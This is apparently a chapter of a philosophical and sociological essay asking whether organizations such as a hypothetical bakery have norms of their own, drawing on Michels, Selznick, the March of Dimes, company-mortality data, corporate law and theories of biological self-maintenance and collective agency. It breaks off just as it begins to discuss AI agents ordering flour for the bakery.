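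Barnard's condition applies even to this charity, which doesn't depend on customers but still needs people willing to teach. It also applies to a village choir with no money, which lasts as long as enough singers find the evenings worth their time. The bakery differs from the choir because few of its people would come in at four in the morning just because they enjoyed it.

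## When an organization's survival conflicts with its founders' and owners' purposes

The bakery described earlier was set up to feed workers on a two-year building site. If its founders' purpose is the only standard it has to meet, it should close when the site does. Staying open wouldn't by itself show that the bakery had a standard of its own, because the bakers might want to keep their jobs. So when an organization outlives its purpose, we also have to ask who wanted it to continue.

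### Officials who live off their party

The German sociologist Robert Michels gave the classic account of this problem in a 1911 book on political parties. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, in which he had been active. The party promised a revolution and claimed to run itself democratically, but Michels argued that a small group of leaders controlled it. He wrote "Who says organization, says oligarchy," meaning that other organizations would also come to be controlled by a few leaders.

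*Oligarchy*, a selection from Michels's book, begins with practical problems. Ten thousand members can't meet to settle every dispute, so they elect delegates. The delegates' work becomes more technical, until ordinary members can neither check it nor do it themselves. In the party's early days, local organizers kept their ordinary jobs and earned little or nothing from party work, but full-time officials later replaced most of them. Of 141 students at the party's school in Berlin, 52 were already employed by the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as they finished the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labour.

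Michels thought officials who depended on the party for a living would put its survival before its aims. As Drochon explains in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (2020), Michels believed the party had stopped being a means and become an end in itself, which sociologists call goal displacement. He later used this idea to explain why European socialist parties failed to oppose the First World War despite their principles, arguing that they could not resist the nation state because they depended on it for their existence.

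This explanation doesn't require the party to have an interest of its own, since the officials had salaries to protect. Michels also reports a less selfish motive: socialists saw organization as the only way to achieve socialism, so they thought it better to give up internal democracy than the organization. Even with this motive, they valued the organization as a means to socialism.

The evidence is also limited. Michels relied heavily on one party, and much of his experience came from Marburg, where the members were mostly craftsmen and unusually deferential to academics. Max Weber, his mentor, objected in a 1910 letter that power doesn't always make people conservative. According to Drochon, later critics have argued that many ordinary members wanted better living conditions more than a revolution. If so, officials who quietly dropped the revolution were doing what the members wanted, and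 the party had failed to update its programme more than it had lost its purpose.

### Concessions for the sake of survival

The American sociologist Philip Selznick studied an organization that survived by giving up part of its purpose. Congress chartered the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build electric and navigation works in a poor region of the southern United States. Besharov and Khurana (2012), in *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, retell Selznick's account of its farm programme, which the authority ran with local agencies. Working with them won the authority powerful supporters and helped it avoid dissolution long enough to develop its electric power business. But it also led the authority to defend relatively prosperous farmers and oppose conservation policies it was originally meant to promote.

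Survival allowed the authority to achieve one of its purposes at the expense of another, so it did not simply give up its purposes to survive. Its managers could reasonably have thought that a dissolved agency would achieve neither. Selznick's 1949 book covers a single organization, so it can show how such a bargain comes about but not how common it is.

In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), Selznick distinguished between an organization that people treat as an expendable tool and an institution that they value for itself. An organization becomes an institution when people infuse its way of doing things with value "beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand." According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, his test was whether participants would give up a structure once it became less efficient. Suppose the bakery could save money by buying frozen dough, and no customer could taste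 the difference. If the owner and staff refused because they were proud of making their own, they would be treating the bakery as more than a tool.

Selznick explained that people prize an organization in this way largely because it meets personal and group needs. On this explanation, people do the caring, not the organization itself. However, in a passage that Besharov and Khurana quote, he also wrote that "what is good for the operative system" may not serve the institution's ideals. The phrase suggests that something could be good for the organization itself, but it could just mean whatever keeps the organization running, as oil is good for an engine.

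### The foundation that outlived polio

Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. By the 1950s it had 3,100 local chapters, run almost entirely by volunteers. It funded Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, which came into use in April 1955. New cases soon fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful. The foundation is now called the March of Dimes and works on the health of mothers and babies.

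Sociologists often use the foundation as their example of an organization that achieved its goal and found another, and they usually cite *The Volunteers* (1957) by David Sills of Columbia University. Sills was particularly interested in the foundation's devoted volunteers, according to Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*. His book appeared a year before the foundation announced its new cause, so it doesn't cover how the change turned out.

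Later accounts suggest that the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, decided early on that it would continue, before he knew what its next cause would be. March of Dimes records in its own history that he had been preparing the next move for five years when he announced it on 22 July 1958. If that is right, he began in about 1953, before the large trial that showed the vaccine worked. In a Columbia University oral history, one of O'Connor's advisers recalls him saying, on the day he announced the victory over polio, that the foundation was considering mental health. It chose arthritis and birth defects instead.

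This is good evidence that O'Connor, who had led the foundation since 1938, treated its survival as more than a means of fighting polio. Many supporters who had volunteered to defeat polio did not automatically transfer their loyalty to the foundation. Arizona State University's *The March of Dimes Foundation* reports that gifts to the polio programme shrank after the vaccine, leaving the polio chapters short of money. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reports that the foundation lost donations, volunteers and public support after it first broadened its mission, then recovered once it concentrated on birth defects.

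Whether the foundation had outlived its purpose also depends on how we describe that purpose. If the purpose was to stop polio epidemics, the foundation had almost achieved it by 1958. If it was to protect children from disabling conditions, there was plenty left to do, and it would have been wasteful to break up a national network of fundraisers and build another. Roosevelt died in 1945, so he could not clarify which purpose he had meant.

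The case may be famous because it is unusual. A charity that achieves its goal and closes is less likely to attract a sociologist or leave anyone to write its history. To find out how often survival becomes an end in itself, someone would have to list organizations that had achieved their goals and count how many closed.

### Organizations that do badly and carry on

In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), the sociologists Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker examined organizations that perform badly for years without closing. According to the book's description on PaperBackSwap, a book-trading site, they argue that managers do much to determine how well an organization performs, but whether it persists depends on the often competing interests of owners, managers, workers and the public.

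Suppose the bakery covers its costs but earns nothing on the 200,000 euros its owner has invested. If she could get that money out and put it in a savings account at 3 percent, she would earn 6,000 euros a year. But Marta gets the same wage, the landlord the same rent and the neighbours the same bread whether or not the owner earns a return. All of them would lose something if the bakery closed, so they may try to keep it open, for instance by accepting a lower rent or a smaller pay rise, even though it is failing by the owner's standard.

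Meyer and Zucker's argument therefore counts against the idea that an organization lasts only as long as it serves its owners. It gives no reason to think that the organization itself wants anything, because the people who depend on it are enough to explain why it lasts. Their examples are also limited to organizations that persisted, so we can't learn from them how many equally poor performers closed.

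In all these cases, somebody wanted the organization to continue. A case in which nobody did would be more telling. Suppose everyone at the bakery would be happy to leave, but each person believes that the others need the work. The rota, the standing order for flour and the rule about replacing staff could then keep the bakery open for years. Luhmann's theory would describe this well, because each decision would lead to another regardless of what anyone wanted. But the bakery's staying open would not show that it had norms of its own.

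### Owners who close or sell a healthy firm

Most new businesses don't last ten years. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, roughly four in five new business establishments survive their first year, about half survive five years and about a third survive ten. In Britain, about two in five new businesses are still active after five years, according to the Office for National Statistics. The US figures count individual places of business, so they aren't quite comparable with the British ones. Neither set separates businesses that failed from those whose owners chose to stop.

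That difference is large. In 2003 Brian Headd, an economist at the US Small Business Administration, used a government survey that asked owners how their businesses had been doing when they closed. The owners described about a third of the closed businesses as successful. Some may have overrated their businesses, but owners can have many ordinary reasons for closing a successful firm, such as retirement, illness or a better job.

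If the bakery's owner turns 65 and closes a shop with a full order book, her purposes prevail over the shop's survival. This doesn't show that the bakery had no standard of its own, just as farmers' slaughter of healthy pigs doesn't show that nothing is good or bad for a pig. Closures by choice show that owners have the power to end a firm and often use it. They don't settle whether a closure involves any loss beyond the losses to people.

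A public company has many owners, who can sell their shares without closing the company. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the financial database Compustat, and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

Their main difficulty was that thousands of the companies still existed when the data ended. Leaving these out makes company lifespans look too short, because the longest-lived companies are the most likely to be missing. Without the survivors, the half-life (the time it takes for half of a group of companies to disappear) was about seven years. When Daepp and colleagues included them, counting each as having lasted at least as long as the data covered it, the half-life rose to between 10.5 and 12 years, depending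 on the method.

They also found that a company's risk of disappearing hardly changed with its age. If that risk is a constant λ per year, the share of companies remaining after t years is e^(−λt), and the half-life is about 0.69/λ. Their estimate of 0.058 for λ gives a half-life of about 12 years. The result seems to conflict with evidence that new organizations fail more often than old ones, but a company may have existed for years before it was listed, and selling shares to the public gives it money to operate on for a while.

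The risk that a company disappears can't be constant for all companies forever. Daepp and colleagues calculated that, at a rate of about 10 percent a year, only one company in 22,000 would last 100 years and almost none would last 200. Yet several companies have lasted for centuries, including the Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, which is said to date from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

The ways in which the companies disappeared matter more here than how long they lasted:

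| Reason for disappearing | Share of companies (%) |
|---|---|
| Merger or acquisition | 45.1 |
| Other | 28.0 |
| No longer listed | 15.2 |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5 |
| Liquidation | 3.5 |
| Taken private | 2.8 |
| Reverse acquisition, leveraged buyout or new format | 1.2 |

Mergers and acquisitions were more than five times as common as bankruptcies and liquidations combined. This fits the view that shareholders treat a company as something to sell when the price is right. But the table doesn't show who wanted each merger, which weakens this evidence. Some managers may have hoped to run a larger company, and some failing companies may have found a buyer before they collapsed. The large "other" category could also include many failures.

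It is unclear whether a merger even counts as a death. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) looked at 53 companies that were in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, in 1984 but not in 2021. Their lifetimes ranged from 13 years for an oil company to 259 for a brewery. The study counted takeovers as deaths but compared some of them to a caterpillar becoming a butterfly.

Suppose a chain buys the bakery and keeps the ovens, the recipes and all twelve employees, but sets the prices and does the hiring from its head office. Marta may notice little difference. For Luhmann, it would matter whether decisions at the shop still built on the bakery's own earlier decisions or only on the chain's. This can't be determined from a database of sales reports, which shows only how long companies report sales separately. An organization may keep itself going for much longer than that.

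### What the law means by a company's interest

Directors owe their duties to the company. When someone accuses them of a breach, a court has to decide what the company's interest was, a question sociologists leave more open. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole, meaning its shareholders.

The UK Supreme Court, in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA and others* (2022), considered what happens to this duty when a company is in financial trouble. In May 2009, AWA's directors paid a dividend of 135 million euros to its only shareholder, Sequana. AWA was solvent at the time, but it faced pollution costs of uncertain size, and it went into insolvent administration almost ten years later. BTI, which had taken over AWA's legal claims, argued that the directors should have considered AWA's creditors.

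The court unanimously rejected the claim, because a real risk of future insolvency was not enough. But it confirmed that a company's interests include those of its creditors as a whole once the company is insolvent or close to it, or once an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. Directors must then weigh the creditors' interests against the shareholders', giving the creditors' interests more weight as the company's difficulties grow, and priority once an insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable.

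To see why the balance shifts, suppose the bakery is a company with 50,000 euros and debts of the same amount. The owner, its only shareholder, could stake all the money on a plan with a one in five chance of bringing back 150,000. If the plan works, she keeps 100,000 after paying the debts, so on average she gains 20,000. If it fails, she loses nothing, since her shares were already worthless. The creditors would get back 50,000 if the bakery closed now, but only 10,000 on average if she gambles. A director who considered only the shareholder's interest would take the bet.

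The UK Supreme Court held that directors owe this duty to the company and not to the creditors directly. Shareholders can't excuse a breach of it. The court still treated the company's interests as those of its shareholders and creditors, although these rules may suggest that the company has a separate interest of its own. The company's survival doesn't count for its own sake. If an insolvent liquidation is inevitable and the bakery's directors keep it open for three more months at the creditors' expense, they breach their duty to the company by making it last longer.

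German law comes closer to treating survival as part of a company's interest. In 1917 the industrialist Walther Rathenau argued that large companies had become national institutions and that shareholders shouldn't treat them as purely private property. Critics named this idea the "enterprise in itself". Today, under the German Corporate Governance Code, the boards of listed companies should ensure that the company survives and keeps creating value, while taking account of shareholders, employees and other people connected with it. The code's term for this is the interest of the enterprise.

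A German board therefore can't treat the company merely as a way to pay dividends, and it has a duty to keep the company going until the shareholders vote to dissolve it. That vote requires three-quarters of the capital represented at a meeting, and the shareholders don't have to show that dissolution would be good for the enterprise.

France's 2019 PACTE law amended the Civil Code to require that a company be managed in its own interest, with consideration for the social and environmental issues its activity raises. The amended article also requires founders to set up a company in the common interest of its members. The wording separates the company's interest from that of its members but doesn't define either.

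French criminal law already made a similar distinction. A manager who uses a company's money for private ends, against the company's interest, can commit a crime even while owning all the shares. If the bakery were a French company, its owner could in this sense wrong it by paying for a holiday from its account, though no other shareholder would lose money. This is probably the best legal example of an interest that belongs to the company, but a more ordinary explanation is that the rule protects the miller, the bank and the employees, who rely on the money being there.

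Even if a court rejected that explanation and held that the owner had wronged only the company, the standard would still come from lawmakers. If they repealed it, the bakery would lose this interest even though its kitchen, accounts and staff had not changed.

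## Whether having to survive gives an organization norms of its own

Even if lawmakers took away every legal interest a company has, the bakery would still have to cover its costs or close. Someone looking for a standard that belongs to the bakery itself might therefore begin with what it needs to survive. The argument has three steps:

1. If a system's activity maintains the conditions of its own existence, whatever sustains that activity is good for the system, and whatever undermines it is bad for the system.
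2. A firm's activity does this, because its sales pay for the work that makes further sales possible.
3. So some things are good or bad for a firm itself, which means that it has norms of its own.

The conclusion follows if the first two steps are true. Philosophers of biology developed the idea behind the first step to explain how an organ can fail. The second step compares a firm to an organism, and most objections to it concern the people who make up the firm.

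### How an organ can fail

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. If it stops pumping, it has failed, but a heart that pumped silently would not have failed. The most common explanation appeals to evolution. Past hearts helped animals survive by pumping, which is why animals have hearts today, so a heart is supposed to pump.

Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (2002), object that the evolutionary explanation makes functions depend on an animal's ancestry and not on how the animal works. If an exact copy of a living animal came about by accident, its heart would keep it alive but would have no function, because the copy would have no ancestors. Mild short-sightedness and heart failure also count equally as failures under this explanation, although only heart failure is fatal.

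Christensen and Bickhard start from the whole system instead. Suppose it has three processes, A, B and C. A can continue only while B and C stay within a certain range, and B and C depend on the others in the same way. Each process serves a function by meeting the needs of the others, and something has gone wrong when one of those needs goes unmet. A failure is more serious the more processes depend on what failed. When a heart stops, blood no longer carries nutrients to the cells, and everything else in the body depends on the cells. A short-sighted monkey, by contrast, may get by if it listens more carefully for predators.

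Such a system must also do work that helps hold it together. A rock holds together without doing anything, and splitting it produces two smaller rocks. Splitting a cell at an arbitrary point usually kills it, because the processes that held it together stop. Christensen and Bickhard also count species and cities as such systems. They explain that reproduction holds a species together, but they don't explain what holds a city together, so their list gives only weak support for including firms.

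Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, turned this approach into a definition. A part has a function in a system if three conditions hold:

- The part helps to maintain the system's organization.
- The system's organization helps to produce and maintain the part.
- The system produces several distinct structures that help to maintain it in different ways.

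A heart meets these conditions because it keeps the body going, the body builds and feeds it, and the body has other organs that do other things. The oxygen an animal breathes also keeps its body going, but the body doesn't make it, so Mossio and colleagues call oxygen useful rather than functional.

They also argue that this circular dependence gives a system norms. Such a system must behave in certain ways or cease to exist, so the conditions of its existence are the norms of its activity.

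An organization must do certain things to survive, but this doesn't show that it ought to survive. Similarly, a candle must have oxygen to keep burning, but someone who wants a dark room can agree with this without thinking that the candle ought to keep burning. Christensen and Bickhard answer a related charge of circularity, that they explain norms by self-maintenance and self-maintenance by norms. They reply that self-maintenance combines two physical facts, doing work and holding together, and that each can occur without the other. This answers the charge, but it doesn't show that continuing to exist is good for anything.

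Organisms also do things that don't help them last. Mossio and colleagues accept that on their account an animal's reproductive organs have no function for the animal. They suggest that these organs have a function in a larger system, such as a line of descent, but admit that nobody has worked out a theory of such systems. A similar problem would arise if the bakery used some of its savings to help Ines open a bakery in the next town. This wouldn't help keep the first bakery going, but it would be odd to conclude from this alone that the first bakery had malfunctioned.

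### Why a candle flame is a problem

A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises more wax, and creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases. It therefore maintains the conditions it needs to exist. If the first step of the argument is true, a draught that blows out the flame is bad for it, which few people would accept.

Mossio and colleagues try to separate flames from organisms with their condition about distinct structures. A cell's membrane keeps its molecules concentrated, while its DNA is a template for making proteins. A flame contains many kinds of molecules, but they all combine to produce a single pattern, the flame, so on this view no part of it has a function.

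This condition does not exclude enough to support the argument. Mossio and colleagues derive norms from circular dependence alone, and they explicitly say that flames have this dependence. They deny only that the parts of a flame have functions, so the draught could still be bad for the flame as a whole. A flame may also make more than one contribution to maintaining itself, since its heat melts the wax and its rising gases draw in air.

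Christensen and Bickhard give a better reason for distinguishing a cell from simpler feedback. When a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker, the howl feeds itself, but the amplifier does almost all the work of sustaining it. A cell has its own machinery for converting energy and responding flexibly to disturbances, whereas a flame burns in much the same way whether it has an hour's wax left or a minute's.

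Deacon and García-Valdecasas propose a different requirement in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*. A self-organizing process tends to bring about its own end, as a flame does by using up its wax. They describe how two such processes can be linked so that each restrains the other's tendency to run itself down and supplies conditions the other needs. A lone flame doesn't meet this requirement because it isn't linked to a second process in this way.

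The most useful addition for judging firms is adaptivity, which Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced in 2005. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, explain that an adaptive system can detect changes that are leading towards its breakdown and alter itself or its surroundings to avoid it. A bacterium that swims away from poison is adaptive, while a candle flame is not, because it can do nothing about a shortage of wax. With this addition, the first step applies only to systems that maintain themselves and adjust their activity when threatened. This makes the step more plausible, because the difference between sugar and poison now affects what the system does and is not just something an observer has noticed.

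Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, defends later versions of the organizational account against the philosopher Justin Garson, who objects that they apply to many simple systems that are plainly not alive. Rider replies that the account is a general model of living systems and not a definition of them, so biologists should judge it by how well it guides experiments, and a few odd cases don't refute it. This is a good defence of the account as biology, but it weakens the argument about firms. If a firm fits a model that is useful for studying cells, that is a reason to study the firm in the same way, but it doesn't show that anything is good or bad for the firm.

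### Whether only living things have something at stake

Hans Jonas excluded the flame more directly. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that a machine exists whether it is running or switched off, whereas an organism has to keep going in order to exist. He also argued that an organism is concerned with its own existence because it can always die. Jonas thought that engineers who explained purpose by feedback had confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship serves the navy's purpose but has nothing at stake itself.

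In *Mind in Life* (2007), Evan Thompson built on Jonas and Varela to argue that an organism, by producing and maintaining itself, acquires a point of view from which things matter. Sugar, for example, has the same chemical structure whether or not anything eats it, but is food only for an organism that can use it.

Part of this argument supports the case that the bakery has norms of its own, since the bakery, like Jonas's organism and unlike his machine, lasts only while its activities continue. But it lacks what he considered essential, because it isn't alive and, as far as anyone can tell, has no concern about its future.

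Critics can reply that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. If having something at stake only means that a system will cease to exist unless it does certain things, then the bakery has something at stake. If it means being alive, firms are excluded by definition. If it means feeling concern, Jonas has to show that a bacterium feels concern, which is at least as hard as showing that it has norms. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly argue that treating agency as something that simply comes with life risks becoming a form of vitalism unless the theorist explains what kind of organization produces agency.

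Jonas defended the link with life by arguing that we know from our own experience what it is like to be a body that needs things, and that this lets us recognize need in other living bodies. The inference is strong for a dog, which shares much of our anatomy and ancestry, and weaker for a bacterium. It is weaker still for a bakery, because it has no metabolism and every feeling we can find in it belongs to one of its people. His argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that firms have a stake in anything, but it doesn't prove that they have none.

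### Whether a firm keeps itself going

The bakery's ordering, baking, selling and paying of wages depend on one another, and each contributes something different, so the bakery comes closer than a flame to meeting the conditions that Mossio and colleagues set. The routines and posts that the bakery creates could have functions by their definition. For example, the rota helps get the bread baked, and the managers keep the rota going. A line of wedding cakes that lost money every month would be a malfunction, because the bakery would be maintaining something that helped ruin it.

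Taken literally, the definition has the strange result that staff such as Marta cannot have functions, though their posts could. Marta contributes to the bakery, but the bakery did not produce her, so she is useful to it in the way that oxygen is useful to an animal.

The following table compares the bakery with a flame and a bacterium.

| Question | Candle flame | Bacterium | Bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
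| Does its activity help to keep it going? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its activities form a unit |
| Does it produce distinct structures that help in different ways? | Probably not | Yes | Yes, such as posts and routines |
| Does it adjust when something threatens it? | No | Yes | Yes, through its members |
| Is it alive? | No | Yes | No |

The entry about adjusting is the most disputed. When flour becomes more expensive, it is the owner who raises prices, and she may do so only to protect her income. A critic could compare the bakery to the howl from the loudspeaker, and its people to the amplifier that produces it.

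The comparison fails in one important way, because the howl does nothing to keep the amplifier running, whereas the bakery's sales pay the wages that keep the bakers coming in. The bakers are therefore part of what the bakery's activity sustains. A defender can add that nobody concludes that an animal regulates nothing just because its cells do all the regulating. Cells can even act against their own survival, as in Stapleton and Froese's example of apoptosis, in which a body causes some of its cells to destroy themselves.

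Unlike a cell, Marta has plans of her own and can decide whether keeping the bakery open suits them. The defender's best answer is that some rules make people respond to the state of the firm whatever their private aims, such as the rule that stops equipment purchases when the reserve runs low. The bookkeeper and the shop manager may follow it only to keep their jobs, but the size of the reserve determines when they act. This answer doesn't work for a bakery whose owner decides everything as she pleases.

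The defender might also say that it doesn't matter who regulates the bakery. Warmth is good for a kitten even when its mother provides it, so a high reserve could be good for the bakery even if only its members maintain it. But the kitten can also do things to keep itself alive. If the defender excludes the flame because it lacks adaptivity, the bakery needs some adaptivity of its own.

#### Members who leave and owners who close the firm

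Hejl's point that people belong to several groups and can leave any of them also counts against the comparison with organisms. So does the owner's right to close the firm for personal reasons, such as retirement, since no part of an animal has a comparable right to end the animal's life.

Leaving by itself is not a serious problem, because bodies lose and replace cells all the time, and a system whose parts never left would have little need to maintain itself. Marta's ability to resign makes the bakery more precarious, because it has to keep giving her reasons to stay. If precariousness is a source of norms, her freedom to leave may strengthen the case that the bakery has some.

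The owner's power to dissolve the firm is harder to explain. Someone who kills an animal interferes with it from outside, whereas the owner can close the bakery by following the company's own rules. Those rules let the owner close a profitable bakery for reasons unrelated to its survival, provided the decision is properly made. The defender has to explain why a norm of survival would be more truly the bakery's own than these rules.

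The best explanation is probably that people can change the rules but can't change what the bakery needs to keep operating. Even if they rewrote the company's articles to make closing it almost impossible, it would stop baking without flour. But whether unmet needs are bad for the bakery depends on the first step of the argument.

#### Law and contract

A critic may also say that the law, rather than the bakery itself, holds the bakery together. Registration makes the company a legal person. Contracts bind it to the miller and the landlord, and courts can enforce them. Without the law, there might be only thirteen people and some ovens whose ownership is disputed.

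Organisms also depend on conditions they didn't make, such as the oxygen, food and gravity that Mossio and colleagues mention. If this dependence doesn't stop organisms from maintaining themselves, a bakery could also maintain itself while depending on laws it didn't make.

This reply shows that something can maintain itself while depending on outside support. It doesn't fully answer the critic, because the law helps determine which debts and ovens belong to the bakery, while oxygen doesn't determine which parts belong to an animal. A company relies on courts and registrars for part of its boundary, whereas an animal maintains its own skin.

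However, a business can operate without most of this legal support. Suppose three friends bake bread in a home kitchen and sell it for cash, without registering a company or signing anything. Sales still pay for flour, and customers return because the last loaf was good. The friends may fall out over money more easily than partners with a written contract, and a bank may refuse to lend to them. But their activities support one another as they would in a registered firm, so the loop doesn't depend on registration. The law makes a firm more stable and gives it clearer boundaries, which suggests that firms differ in how far they maintain themselves.

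### Starlings, ants and institutions

Stapleton and Froese, who belong to the enactive school, tested groups against the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed. The enactive school traces agency and cognition to how living bodies maintain themselves and deal with their surroundings. Stapleton and Froese count a group as a collective agent only if both the group and its members are agents. Robots working together usually fail this test both individually and as a group, because people designed their goals and decided what counts as a unit.

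Stapleton and Froese doubt that a flock of starlings could generate norms of its own, even though its members are real agents. A 1987 computer model reproduces flocking with three rules: each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and stays near the centre of the group. Stapleton and Froese accept that a flock moves itself and may even be a genuine unit. But they argue that the flock exists whenever the birds follow the rules and stops existing when they don't, so it can't be in danger and adjust its behaviour to recover.

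Colonies of ants, bees and termites are better candidates for having norms of their own. A colony's food stores and internal temperature can be too high or too low, and its members act to correct them. Chemical markers show who belongs, and some members die defending the nest. Members are so specialized that they can't survive alone. Even so, only the members' behaviour holds the colony together, and when an ant colony moves to a new nest, each ant has to walk there.

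A multicellular animal's body, by contrast, may control its cells so closely that they have little agency of their own. Stapleton and Froese therefore place insect colonies between flocks and bodies, and consider them the clearest example of collective agency.

The bakery resembles a colony in the respect that matters most for norms. It can have a year's money left or three weeks', and people in it can change what it does before the money runs out, whereas a flock has no such margin. But the bakers depend on the bakery much less than ants depend on their colony. Stapleton and Froese suggest that human institutions may meet the conditions, since institutions outlast the people passing through them and can have their own legal standing. They are discussing institutions in general, though, and don't test a firm in detail.

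Their requirement that both the collective and its parts be agents also addresses a separate question from the one about norms. If machines replaced all twelve employees, the bakery would no longer be a collective agent in their sense, because its parts would not be agents. That alone wouldn't settle whether anything was good or bad for the business.

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) reaches a more definite conclusion. She applies the same three conditions to groups and argues that some meet them without being alive. Members create and maintain the relations that make the group a unit, partly by talking about it, and develop the norms that guide its actions. She grants that a group meets the conditions only because it has living members, but thinks the group itself meets them.

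One of Tomczyk's examples, taken from the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass, is a queue. The people in it make newcomers go to the back, which none of them could do alone. This is good evidence that a group can influence its members, but weaker evidence that the group has norms in the sense that a bacterium does, because nothing seems to go wrong for a queue when the last person has been served and it disappears. Her argument doesn't adequately distinguish the rules a group enforces, which resemble Luhmann's norms, from the conditions it needs to survive.

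She also accepts that observers partly decide where an agent's boundaries lie. If we treat the kitten and its mother as one system, for example, the kitten's movement comes from within that system. This flexibility raises a problem for the bakery. If we can draw the boundary around the bakery alone or around the bakery and its miller, a price that is bad for one system may be good for the other, and we choose which system to ask about.

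McGann, in *Situated Agency* (2014), doubts that norms lie inside individuals. A tailor cuts cloth well or badly by standards that depend on the fabric, the customer, the trade and current fashion. Similarly, what counts as a good loaf depends on Marta's training, the oven and what people in the town like to eat. If McGann is right, it may be a mistake to ask whether this standard belongs to Marta or to the bakery. His view applies less well to survival, because the bakery closes if people don't buy the bread, even though the town's tastes affect whether they do.

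### Groups with goals but no need to survive

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit instead define an agent as something that represents how things are, has motives about how things should be, and acts on both. One of their first examples is a small robot that finds cylinders lying on their sides and sets them upright. The robot doesn't need to maintain itself to meet this definition, and neither does a group.

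They argue that a group's judgments can't always match those of most of its members. Suppose the bakery will buy a second van only if the hotel's custom is secure and the bakery has enough savings. Three people vote:

| Person | Is the hotel's custom secure? | Are the savings sufficient? | Should we buy the van? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shop manager | Yes | No | No |
| Bookkeeper | No | Yes | No |
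| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. To be consistent, the bakery has to reject at least one majority view. If it lets the votes on custom and savings decide, it will buy a van that most of these people think it should not buy. List and Pettit conclude that a group can have attitudes that we can't simply infer from its members' attitudes.

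This explains how the bakery could have goals, including goals unrelated to survival. The bakery on the building site could aim to close after two years and pursue that goal rationally. But the goals may well come from the people who set up or run the group, so the argument doesn't show that anything is good for the group apart from what people want from it. List and Pettit accept normative individualism, the principle that something is good only if it is good for individual people or other sentient beings. They would give groups legal rights only where this benefits individuals.

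This view faces a problem that Frank Hindriks discusses in *How Autonomous Are Collective Agents?* (2014). He argues that we can hold companies morally responsible only if they can respond to moral reasons. But if they can, they seem entitled to the same rights as other autonomous agents, including a right to life and a right not to be owned. Hardly anyone thinks that buying a company is wrong in the way that buying a person is. Hindriks's solution draws on normative individualism, according to which only the interests of individuals matter in themselves.

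The word "interest" can blur the difference between what is bad for something and what people have a moral reason to prevent. Poison is bad for a bacterium, yet most people feel no duty to protect bacteria. Closing could likewise be bad for the bakery without giving anyone a moral reason to keep it open. Even if the argument from self-maintenance succeeds, it shows only that some things are bad for the bakery.

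### Three positions on the bakery's norms

If the bakery has norms of its own, closing is bad for it even in the case described at the start, where the owner was ready to retire and nobody suffered. Closing on time would also be bad for the building-site bakery, although it had done exactly what its founders wanted. These results are strange but not absurd, since death can be bad for an animal even when the timing suits everyone else. It is harder to accept that other social patterns that keep themselves going would have norms too. In a feud, each act of revenge provokes the next, and the families may change tactics when a truce looks likely. If that is enough for norms, peace is bad for the feud. A defender can reply that a feud produces too little of what it needs, but the bakery doesn't produce its own bakers either.

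If the bakery has only **borrowed norms**, its successes and failures belong to its owners, members, customers or neighbours. *Institutions, functions, purposes* (2008) supports this view, arguing that organizations have no inherent functions and that many participants create, sustain and change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* suggests that some institutions, perhaps including governments, have defining ends or functions. But even if a bakery's defining end is to provide bread, that end is different from survival, because the bakery could stay in business by becoming a phone shop.

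Defenders of this position have to accept that there may be no single answer to whether the bakery is doing well. It may be failing the owner, who earns nothing on her investment, while serving Marta well. They also have to explain why a bacterium's norms are not borrowed too. They can point out that a bacterium makes its own parts and can survive without anyone wanting it to, whereas the bakery relies on people who make choices about it. That difference is substantial, and it makes borrowed norms the more natural description for a small firm run entirely at its owner's discretion.

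The remaining possibility is that organizations have norms of their own to varying degrees. Stapleton and Froese think agency varies in how far a system sets itself apart, initiates its own interactions and generates its own norms. They add that an agent needn't show all three at every moment, since a lizard that plays dead is still an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson also reject all-or-nothing agency, but they warn against ranking systems on a single scale, because one system can have more of one feature and less of another. A bakery with standing rules for protecting its reserve would have a better claim to norms of its own than one whose owner decides everything, even if both earned the same profit.

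This fits the differences between firms, but it makes the original question harder to answer. A bakery can regulate itself to a greater or lesser degree, though it is much less clear what it would mean for closing to be 40 percent bad for it, or bad for it only in some respects. The position also awkwardly implies that the bakery might have a stronger claim to a good of its own if it made resigning almost impossible for Marta. Stapleton and Froese warn that giving an institution more agency as a whole would greatly reduce the liberties of the people in it.

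## Whether AI agents can form a social system in Luhmann's sense

Suppose the bakery leaves its flour orders to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with many steps. The miller uses another for sales. The bakery's agent asks for ten sacks, the miller's agent offers eight at the old price or ten at a higher one, and the bakery's agent takes the eight. Nobody reads the exchange, and the bakery's owner notices only that eight sacks arrive.

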